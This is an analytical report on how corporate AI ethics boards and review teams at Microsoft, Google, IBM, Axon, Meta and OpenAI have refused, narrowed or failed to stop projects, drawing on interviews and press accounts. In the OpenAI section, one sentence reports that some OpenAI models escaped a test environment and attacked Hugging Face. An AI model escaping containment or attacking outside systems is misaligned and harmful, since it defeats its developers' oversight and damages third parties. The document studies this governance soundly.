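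In 2024 the research firm RIWI surveyed 421 developers for scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This suggests that troubling projects commonly go ahead, but it doesn't show that anyone objected to them at the time, since regret often comes later.

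### When a committee has to approve

A small minority of Ali and colleagues' informants said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development. If it showed a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Most of the informants who had such a process liked it. Others felt they were in a weaker position than privacy and security staff, whose checks were already compulsory. Ali also favours formal authority because, she told Stanford HAI, product teams can ignore an ethics worker who approaches them as an equal. She warns that a team may tick the boxes for steps it is willing to take and ignore those that need real thought.

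Ahlawat and colleagues found compulsory reviews at the companies with the most developed programmes. Named people had to approve a product at each of several checkpoints. Ethics staff could demand essential changes before a release and leave less urgent ones for later. At one company, the reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff chased product teams to take part. The reviews became compulsory once leaders backed them.

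Even when a review is compulsory, the reviewer may not be able to stop a launch. An applied scientist joined the preparations for a major launch at a company with clear ethics guidelines and a defined release procedure. The scientist learned that the product would ship in three months and that "[i]t doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The project was reviewed, but a refusal would not have bound anyone. This is a single account, but it concerns the kind of launch that matters most here, one that is a high priority for the company's leaders.

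Only one of these studies asked systematically whether a committee could stop a deployment. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people from companies, governments, universities and non-profits between July and September 2023. Eight worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards could decide whether a project went ahead. Three were in health care and two were in finance, where banks already had systems for checking their models. The other three boards, which had no power to decide, were a government board, a fourth health board and the only board in the technology sector.

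The boards with power worked in different ways. One of the health boards decided by majority vote, another needed unanimity, and a third left the decision to its co-chairs. At one health organisation, the whole approval process could take more than a year. The technology board was made up of volunteers who reviewed documents as releases came up.

One technology board is too few to generalize about the industry. The contrast with health care and finance is suggestive, but those industries also have stricter regulators and a longer history of internal checks, so their boards' power may come from the law. Ten of the 17 informants thought responsible-AI governance worked best when it was part of existing controls. Thirteen mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit.

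Hadley and colleagues also asked how the boards measured success, and nobody could give a clear threshold for it. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and a few people wanted to count the mistakes a board had caught. The interviews show that some committees have the power to refuse projects, but not how many projects they stop.

Some practitioners wanted a much stronger power than any of these boards had. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups said the company should ask whether to build a system at all before asking how to make it fair, and must stop work if the answer is no. They recommended veto powers at many levels, including individual employees, internal committees with members from several disciplines, investors and board members. They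 said the decision to stop should hold regardless of "other considerations".

This diagnosis is convincing, because ethics staff who can only persuade rarely get to ask whether a product should exist. The proposed design has problems, though. The groups wanted to give individual employees a veto through whistleblower protection, which protects the person who objects but does not stop the project. If many employees had a real veto that no one could reverse, one mistaken reviewer could end a useful product. The participants had also chosen to attend a session on responsible AI and did not have to run the imaginary company afterwards.

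### How far to trust the interviews

The studies agree closely, but they are not fully independent. Several teams found informants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and "snowball" sampling, in which each informant suggests others. The field was small, so the same person may have spoken to more than one team, but this cannot be checked because the informants are anonymous. Ahlawat and colleagues also borrowed the idea of ethics entrepreneurs from Ali and colleagues, so they may have been more likely to notice evidence that fitted it.

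Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of the 25 would not allow a recording. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Unhappy employees may be keener to talk, but people who left after a serious dispute may have signed an agreement not to. Widder and colleagues make no claim about how common any concern is, because their respondents were self-selected.

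Successful refusals are probably the biggest gap in the interview evidence. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. An ethics worker who helped stop a product may be bound to secrecy, or may fear that the details would identify her. A prevented harm may also leave nothing to see, a difficulty that came up in Hadley and colleagues' interviews too. The interviews therefore very likely undercount halts. I expect the undercount to be worse for small projects that ended early than for big launches, where a cancellation is hard to hide from staff.

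The studies also include very few compliance staff. Three of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' sample had legal jobs, and Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately left out legal and policy teams. The claim that one lawyer can overrule an unhappy executive therefore comes from ethics staff who watched lawyers work. They may remember when a lawyer stood firm but never hear about cases where an executive listened to the lawyer and took the risk anyway.

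The main interviews are also old for this industry. The most recent took place in September 2023, before any part of the EU's AI Act applied. If ethics staff are heard mainly when they can cite a regulation, their influence should have grown since then on the subjects the Act covers. It may have shrunk on other subjects, as it did for the informants whose teams moved to compliance work. The 2024 survey of developers cannot settle this, because a developer's regret is not evidence of who had the power to stop the project.

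## Projects that ethics panels refused or narrowed, by the companies' own account

The interviews contain few refusals, but three companies have described some of theirs. In September 2021 Reuters published an investigation based on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. It covered four cases in which an internal panel had refused or narrowed a project. Microsoft has since explained how its review works and how many projects go through it.

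### Google Cloud and the borrowers

In September 2020 Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, considered a financial firm's idea of using AI to decide whom to lend to. An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside the company as Lemonaid, discussed the proposal for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October. The system would have learned from past data, so it risked repeating discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

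The committee also told staff to turn down every deal related to creditworthiness until the problem was solved. It had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender, according to the longer version of the investigation in Claims Journal. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who ran responsible AI at Google Cloud and sat on the committee, had been eager for a general ruling, and so had her counterpart in sales. Such a ruling can keep a sales team from spending weeks on a deal that will be rejected.

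This is the most impressive of the four cases because Google Cloud wanted a foothold in AI credit scoring, which it expected to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. However, the committee only postponed that business. It told the sales team that the unit aimed to develop credit products someday, once research on unfair bias had caught up. The pause had lasted 11 months when Reuters reported it. The committee gave an ethical reason, but legal risk may also have influenced the decision, since discrimination in lending is illegal in the United States and a biased system could have led to lawsuits.

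### Google and the reading of emotions

In 2020, Google also held back new services that infer emotions from faces, according to Reuters. The decision came from its Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers.

The ruling left in place an older Google service, released in 2015, that sorted photographs of people by four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. In 2021 a second Google Cloud ethics committee, called Iced Tea, began reviewing this service and blocked 13 further emotions that Google had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment. As of September 2021, the committee had not yet withdrawn the service but was considering a replacement that would describe a frown or a smile without interpreting it. Microsoft went further in 2022 and decided to withdraw its own emotion-reading tools.

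### Microsoft and the copied voice

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. People at risk of losing their speech can use it to preserve their voice, but someone else could use it to fake a politician's. A panel of specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering debated it for more than two years. They consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before they approved the full release in February 2021.

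They required staff trained in the company's AI policy to approve each purchase. Customers had to apply for access and describe their intended use, according to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, which names AT&T and the insurer Progressive among the users.

The limits on the voice software have the longest public record of the four decisions. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), only approved customers could use the software four years after its release, and Microsoft prohibited them from impersonating political figures in ways that could mislead the public. Such limits are probably easier to maintain than a refusal, because the company earns money from the product while obeying them.

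### IBM and the fever camera

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of about 20 department leaders and co-chaired by chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, declined the request. The board reasoned that manual checks would be enough, would intrude less on privacy, and would not leave photographs in an AI database. Reuters does not report how long this deliberation took either.

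Six months later, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face recognition service altogether. The board's refusal lasted, but it applied to a product that the company soon abandoned.

Most IBM projects do not need the full ethics board, now called the Responsible Technology Board. Employees called "focal points" sort the projects in their own business units and handle the low-risk ones, and the board considers the rest, according to IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*. IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust* describes the board as having decision-making power over individual uses of AI.

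### How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use

Microsoft has published much more about its procedure than Google or IBM have. Its training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a real request that went through the Sensitive Uses review. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition to check drivers' identities during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

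The review starts when an employee reports a project through a central tool. Anyone at Microsoft who works on a system that meets one of the review's criteria, such as a risk of serious injury, must report it, whether they are an engineer with a new product or a salesperson with a customer's request. In 2020, more than 145,000 employees took a compulsory course that covered the process, according to Microsoft (2021). The company depends on those employees to recognise sensitive projects, and a salesperson close to a deal has a reason to overlook one.

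The report goes to a local "Responsible AI Champ", who gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team. They look for an earlier decision on a similar case. If they find none, or need more expertise, they take the case to a panel of specialists from across the company. All three police scenarios went to this panel.

For most projects, the Office of Responsible AI's Sensitive Uses team then sets conditions that the project team must meet under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The panel advises on the harder cases. The company's senior leadership decides cases that are both novel and likely to have a large impact.

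Reviewers can require extra safeguards, restrict a service to approved customers, cut part of a project, or refuse it outright. They can also draw a "red line" that applies to later requests of the same kind. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also maintains a list of restricted uses, and Microsoft's rules do not allow it to deploy another company's AI application for those uses.

In the police case, the panel refused to support face recognition at traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough and a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. It agreed to a trial inside the prison, on condition that people kept control of the system and that the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. After Microsoft explained its objections to the traffic-stop use, the customer dropped that part of the plan.

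Microsoft has also said it turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. This may be the same customer. In a speech at Stanford University, Smith said Microsoft had also refused a deal to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the non-profit Freedom House had rated not free. He added that the company had agreed to supply an American prison, Claims Journal (2019) reported.

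### Nineteen hundred cases and no refusal rate

Microsoft processed more than 200 Sensitive Uses cases between July 2019 and January 2021. The total passed 600 by May 2023 and 900 by the company's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The 2026 edition puts it at more than 1,900. The pace rose from about 11 cases a month in the first period to about 38 in the year to June 2026.

Microsoft describes the programme in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports but does not give the number of refusals. The company has said it declined some projects, but outsiders cannot tell whether it refused 1% of projects or 20%.

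The reports describe some reviews in detail. Five of these concerned a security assistant, a voice feature for the Copilot chatbot, a tool that drafts conclusions for radiologists, a health service, and an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings. All five products reached customers, and the review had visible effects on most of them. The radiology tool, for instance, is off by default, and a radiologist must approve its draft before it can enter a patient's record. The voice feature blocks output that differs too much from the voices users can choose.

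These cases suggest that the review usually results in a safer version of the product, though Microsoft would be less likely to publish a case study of a product it abandoned.

Nearly 30% of the cases in the latest year were systems built for particular customers. All the refusals that Microsoft has made public come from this kind of work, where refusing a project means losing a contract but doesn't affect the company's own products.

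### Panels of people who could already decide

The ethics teams in the interviews had to persuade a manager before anything happened, but most of the panels in the Reuters investigation did not, because managers sat on them. Google's company-wide council consisted largely of top executives, and department heads sat on IBM's board. A product manager who disagreed with the Google council's decision would have had to appeal to its members or their superiors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these panels had formal authority, which is the simplest explanation of why their refusals held.

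Google Cloud's Lemonaid committee was more mixed and included social scientists and engineers as well as managers. But its general ban on credit deals also suited the head of responsible AI and her counterpart in sales, so the committee did not have to impose it on an unwilling business.

Microsoft's specialists were less senior, and they took the voice software to the company's president, Brad Smith. He also co-leads the executive council on responsible AI, whose members are corporate vice-presidents from across the business. A product team that ignored a condition would therefore have to answer to people far above it.

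A panel like this can stop a sales team or a product group. It is much less likely to stop the company's leaders, because it is made up of them or reports to them. Reuters describes no case in which a panel refused a project that the chief executive wanted. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, an advocacy group, told Reuters that truly independent and transparent company ethics committees would be better than any other solution, but that he did not think this was realistic.

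Executives also bring their own interests to a review. They know what a product is worth and whose bonus depends on it, which may make them slower to refuse it. But they can also weigh a lost contract against damage to the whole company, which a sales manager with a quarterly target has little reason to do.

### What the companies chose to tell

The people who described these refusals to Reuters were in charge of AI ethics at their companies, so they had an interest in showing that the work mattered. Their best evidence is Google Cloud's written policy on credit, which Reuters quotes. The policy went to staff and told salespeople to turn away business, which makes it harder to invent than an account of a difficult meeting. Less flattering episodes at the same companies, such as Google reviewers' objections to Bard and the closure of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, became public through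 press reports.

These cases are hard to interpret because the companies published incomplete numbers. Google Cloud disclosed that it refused four credit projects, but not how many proposals its committee had considered. Four refusals would suggest a strict committee if it had considered ten proposals, but a lenient one if it had considered a thousand. Microsoft disclosed how many proposals it considered, but not how many it refused.

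The companies may also have given up little by refusing these projects, as the cost model would predict. IBM's refusal fits this well, as does Google's refusal to add 13 emotions to one feature of a cloud service. Custom Neural Voice, by contrast, was a whole product, and Microsoft's panel approved it with conditions. Credit scoring fits less well because the market is large, though Google Cloud expected to enter it later and may have preferred to wait for better technology anyway.

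These cases show that a panel judging by ethical principles can refuse a project and have the company comply, which very few of the interviewees had seen happen. They do not test whether a panel could stop a product that the company's leaders badly wanted.

### When the company changes the criteria

An ethics panel applies principles that its own company wrote and can rewrite, sometimes to make them stricter. Microsoft set a firm limit on police patrol uses as early as 2018, and Lemonaid turned separate refusals into a general ban.

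Google, by contrast, loosened its principles on weapons and surveillance. In 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed uses the company would not pursue. The list covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that Google removed the list in February 2025. The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025).

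Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, gave the reasons in a blog post, writing that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, in a difficult geopolitical situation (Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025)), and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

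The first reason explains why Google might revise its principles, but not why it should remove weapons from the list. The argument about democracies is more substantial. Someone who thinks democratic countries need good military AI could conclude on ethical grounds that the old pledge was a mistake. Google also had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because the pledge had kept it out of a market.

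The change weakened the position of Google's reviewers of military projects. Under the 2018 list, a reviewer could refuse a weapons project by citing a sentence in it, as a compliance officer can cite a prohibition in the AI Act. Now the reviewer has to argue that the planned oversight is not "appropriate", and the project team can disagree. The Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Google on AI Principles revisions* criticised the new wording as vague.

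Google's leaders were able to remove the pledge on their own authority, without having to overrule a committee. A company that wants a prohibition removed from the AI Act, by contrast, has to persuade the European Union's legislators.

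## Ethics boards and teams that were overruled, bypassed or dissolved

A company that can rewrite its ethical principles can also dissolve the board that applies them, or announce a product without consulting the board. Google, DeepMind and Axon all had boards of outsiders that ended early. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI overruled, closed or broke up internal teams. Most of these cases became public because someone resigned, signed a petition or talked to a reporter.

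### Outside boards at Google and DeepMind

Google announced an external advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019 and closed it nine days later. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former American diplomat William Burns. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) describes a plan for the council to meet four times that year to discuss hard questions such as face recognition, and for Google to publish a summary. The members' views would inform the company's work, but they had no vote on any product.

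Google's council failed because of who was on it. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. Google then ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The members never reviewed a project, so the episode shows only that a company can quickly dissolve a board it has just created. Schuett and colleagues advise letting a board choose its own new members, but that would not have helped here, because someone else has to choose the first ones.

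DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling their laboratory to Google in 2014. Four years later the company still would not name the board's members, and outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever considered or refused a project.

The review panel at DeepMind's health division worked much more openly. DeepMind announced the panel when it launched the division in February 2016. *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) described such scrutiny as unusual for a technology company. The panel had nine members, including Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and its annual report covered data protection, security and clinical usefulness (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Much of the panel's work concerned Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's vital signs or blood results are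 abnormal.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google*). The move also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. DeepMind said the panel focused too much on the United Kingdom to suit an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. That is a better reason to add foreign members than to close the panel. Britain's privacy regulator, which had audited the handling of patients' data, said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place. The company could not end the regulator's demands by reorganising, as it had ended the panel.

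### How Axon's board came to vote against the Taser drone

Axon's board lasted about four years and had some success. In 2019 it advised against face recognition on police body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, agreed that it raised "serious ethical concerns" and said the company would not sell it for body cameras "at this time", according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

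In 2021 Axon told its ethics board it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a public report by former board members, describes what followed. The case for the product was serious. Police in the United States shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person often uses a gun instead. A drone could bring the Taser within range while the officer stayed at a safe distance.

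The board spent more than a year on the proposal. It considered only this use and designed a pilot with the strictest safeguards it could think of before it voted. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use of force was lawful before the Taser could fire. Elected legislators would have to authorise the department's use of the drone, officers would have to be at the scene, and the public would be able to see video of every incident. Axon was willing to put safeguards in place.

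Four members thought these safeguards were enough for a pilot in a few cities. The other eight doubted that police departments would follow them. A department's policy has little effect unless somebody enforces it, and American law often shields officers from personal liability. The pilot was based on an ideal department, but the country has about 18,000 departments, and a successful pilot would lead to sales to worse ones. Axon could vet a department but not every officer in it, and officers fired for misconduct often find work at another department.

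Ethics panels can often settle an objection by attaching conditions, as Microsoft's did with its synthetic voice. This was much harder at Axon, because the eight members objected to the state of American policing, which the company could not fix by redesigning a drone. An advisory board is probably weakest in such a case, because it can only advise the company to drop the product.

### Nine resignations and a pause

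Less than three weeks after the vote, and before the board had explained its reasons to the company, Smith announced a much larger plan for Axon to install Taser drones in schools. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones might be installed in ceilings, and a remote operator could fly them with the help of a network of cameras. The board had discussed schools briefly but had never evaluated the idea.

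Axon told the board members about the plan shortly before announcing it. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, said he "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting them, as the board's operating principles required (The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*). Smith told the Associated Press that the public needed to discuss the idea as a way to save lives, and he denied exploiting the shooting. Friedman replied that no emergency justified skipping the board, because Axon would need at least a couple of years to build anything, MPR News reported.

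On 6 June 2022 nine of the twelve members resigned. In a statement published by the Policing Project, they said they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time the company had broken its promise to consult them and embraced the constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Axon announced the same day that it was pausing work on the drone.

Friedman and colleagues connect the pause to the resignations. Smith attributed it to the wider public discussion, but the resignations were a large part of that discussion, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Smith also called the school drone "an idea, not a product" in remarks that Police Magazine published, and said the delivery date he had given was not a real launch schedule. In terms of the cost model, Axon therefore gave up little by waiting, while the damage to its reputation was unusually high that week.

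The members could protest in detail partly because of Smith's announcement. Their non-disclosure agreements covered future products and let them comment only on what Axon had already made public. If Axon had quietly continued to develop the drone, they could still have resigned, but they could hardly have told anyone why.

### What Axon did after the pause

The board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". One of Axon's executive vice-presidents leads the council, though the company says it is independent. A year later, The Markup found no reports from the council and no copy of its operating rules on Axon's website. The old board's reports were no longer there either.

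Smith did not abandon the drone. Friedman and colleagues wrote that by January 2023 he was trying to persuade teachers and policymakers to accept it. Some shareholders also objected, including the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence. It filed a proposal asking Axon to stop developing the drone and complained that Smith would not commit to following the new council's advice. Axon replied that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had analysed, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which carry a device as loud as a rifle to distract people. That September, Axon told The Markup that it was still researching the Taser drone and had none for sale.

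Axon has since moved further into drones. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, November 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal covering the United States and Canada. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, had said earlier that year that it was wrong to write policies stopping the military from arming the company's drones, according to the digital-rights group EFF. One of the nine members who resigned worked at EFF. Bry was talking about soldiers, not police, and neither of Axon's deals shows that it will sell an armed drone, but both make it easier for the company to build and sell one if Smith decides to.

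Axon also changed its position on face recognition. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing Axon cameras that could compare faces with a watch list of 6,341 people police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape. A second list named 724 people with serious criminal warrants. The officers did not see the matches, which colleagues checked later at the station (Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*).

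Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial early research rather than a launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 and the rules for using it were clearer. These are reasonable grounds for revisiting the decision, because the board had objected that the technology was unreliable. Smith also mentioned "insights" from the new council, without describing them. Friedman had to ask Axon through the press to publish the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy, which he could have requested as the board's chair in 2019.

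The legal check on the trial was also weak. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had not received approval, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police answered that they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not have to wait for permission. They had sent the assessment to the commissioner on the day they announced the trial. If they were right about the law, the commissioner, like Axon's old board, was entitled to hear about a project but could not stop it from starting.

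### The Google reviewers who objected to Bard

In late 2022 the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed Google's leaders, who declared a "code red" and rushed to release AI products. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. The employees said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the new tools or try to kill them.

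That December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the team that upheld the company's AI principles. She suggested that the team might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. A product still had to reach 100% on child safety, but she said 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough to launch.

Google's chatbot, Bard, did badly when employees tested it. One said that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February 2023 another posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, asking the company not to launch Bard. In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release, according to a New York Times report republished by Communications Today. People familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google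 released Bard soon afterwards as an "experiment".

Gennai disputes this account. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

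The two accounts differ on what the leaders knew. If Gennai removed the reviewers' recommendation, the leaders may have approved Bard without knowing that two specialists thought it was not ready. By Gennai's account, the leaders saw a longer list of risks and accepted them. The reviewers could not stop the launch in either account, but they may have helped to narrow it, since Google chose a limited release with extra safeguards. Later that year, a privacy regulator's questions delayed Bard's launch in Europe.

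Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary. But Gennai's team had to review research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, and Google Cloud had compulsory reviews of its customer deals and products. This helps explain why the company's best-documented refusals, such as the ban on credit deals, came from Google Cloud. Google had no comparable committee to review a consumer chatbot that its top executives wanted.

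The reviewers also had reason to fear for their careers. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over research. More than a dozen current and former employees described this as a turning point. One former employee said that asking to work on fairness had hurt their performance review.

### Closed teams at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

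Microsoft cut about 10,000 jobs in early 2023 and closed its Ethics and Society team. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) summarises a leaked recording in which executives told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott wanted OpenAI's technology in Microsoft's products as quickly as possible. Some of the team's members lost their jobs and others moved to product teams. Microsoft said it had spent several years building ethics work into its product and design groups, and that hundreds of employees still worked on it.

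Microsoft's Ethics and Society team researched harms and advised product teams that had questions, while the Office of Responsible AI ran the Sensitive Uses review. That office survived, with a growing caseload. When Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, it lost a source of early advice, which can matter a great deal to a product's design, but it kept the process through which it could refuse a project.

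Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers in September 2022. It told Bove that most of them had moved to product teams. Meta also spread its separate Responsible AI team across its product groups that year, then broke the team up in 2023, according to a Chinese commentary from Tencent's research institute (波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*). The commentary adds, without giving evidence, that ethics review at Meta became a rubber stamp.

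An ethics specialist who moves into a product group will usually know what the engineers are building, which several of the ethics workers interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had trouble finding out. But she then reports to a manager whose success depends on the launch, and she may have no colleagues outside the group to back her if she objects to the whole product. The move probably makes it easier to get small changes made but harder to refuse a product, unless a central office keeps the right to refuse.

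OpenAI has repeatedly closed or merged such teams. In May 2024, after both leaders of its Superalignment team resigned, it dissolved the team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In October it dissolved a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led that work and left at the same time, was one of the nine people who had resigned from Axon's ethics board.

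In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A few weeks earlier, some of those models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

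OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled these subjects, and it did not withdraw its story. Both accounts may describe the same arrangement, which OpenAI calls a team and the newspaper does not. The power to stop a model depends more on whether Jain can hold back a release when one of the research leaders objects than on whether they are called a team.

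OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left at about the same time, less than a year after she joined. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and OpenAI named no replacement (Kanchwala, *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*, 2026). OpenAI said that no single person or team is responsible for ethics there, because several research teams consider it as they build models (凤凰网, *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年*, 2026). Bakalar had studied ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. Since this was mainly research, her departure probably did not remove a check on launches. However, sharing responsibility for ethics across teams may leave no one with the specific job of raising objections.

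### The cases compared

The answers to the five questions are similar for most of these reviewers. The employees who opposed Project Maven, Google's work for the American military, were not reviewers, but their protest shows how much people can achieve without formal power. The table omits the teams that Meta and OpenAI closed because no particular project was in dispute at the time.

| Who objected or advised | Must the project come to them? | Does a refusal bind? | Who can override it? | Who can dissolve the group? | What does the company lose by ignoring it? | What became of the project? |
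|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside council, 2019 | No | No | Google's leaders | Google | Bad press | The council reviewed none |
| DeepMind's health panel, 2016–2018 | The panel examined the whole division | No | DeepMind's leaders | DeepMind | Criticism in a public report | Streams moved to Google |
| Axon's board on face recognition, 2019 | Yes, by Axon's promise | No | The chief executive | Axon | Bad press, resignations | Off body cameras until a trial in 2025 |
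| Axon's board on the Taser drone, 2022 | Yes, but Axon broke its promise | No | The chief executive | Axon | Nine resignations, bad press, a shareholder protest | Paused, then back in research by 2023 |
| Google's reviewers of Bard, 2023 | Mostly voluntary | No | Their manager and senior leaders | Google | Leaks to the press | Launched as a limited experiment |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, until 2023 | No | No | Product teams | Microsoft | Little | OpenAI's models went into Microsoft's products |
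| Google employees against Project Maven, 2018 | No | No | Google's leaders | Nobody, though Google could dismiss individuals | Staff, recruits and reputation | Google let the contract expire |

None of these groups could stop a project if the company's leaders wanted it to go ahead. The outcomes still differ, mainly because ignoring some groups had much worse consequences for the company than ignoring others.

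### How protest stopped what a vote could not

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company was building AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. The employees had no formal say over the contract, but Google depended on them to build its products and had to compete with other companies to hire more. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A few days later it published the AI principles, with their pledge on weapons.

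Google's leaders gave way although no reviewer had forced them to. The cost model explains this, since one contract was worth little to a company of Google's size, while losing hundreds of engineers would have been expensive. The nine Axon board members who resigned couldn't withhold labour in this way, but the company had chosen them for their independence and expertise, so their departure was a sign to customers, shareholders and journalists that something was seriously wrong. The Google reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready did not resign together, and the launch was worth far more to Google than Maven was, or than the school drone was to Axon.

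Protest can also lead a company to close a review body. The employees who signed the letter about Kay Coles James used the same method that had worked against Maven, and Google responded by closing the council. Whether or not they were right about her, the company lost a source of outside criticism.

Some stops lasted much longer than others. Google's pledge on weapons lasted more than six and a half years, until February 2025. The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. The pause on Axon's drone lasted 15 months at most, since the company was researching the drone again by September 2023.

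Axon's pause on face recognition lasted more than six years, although nobody had resigned over it. The board deserves some of the credit, but the pause was also easy for Axon to accept. The technology was inaccurate, Smith agreed that it was not ready, and public opposition pushed other large companies to stop selling it to police. Axon's closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, also chose not to use it to identify people through its body cameras. When the technology improved, Axon had less reason to wait, and the board that had recommended the pause no longer existed.

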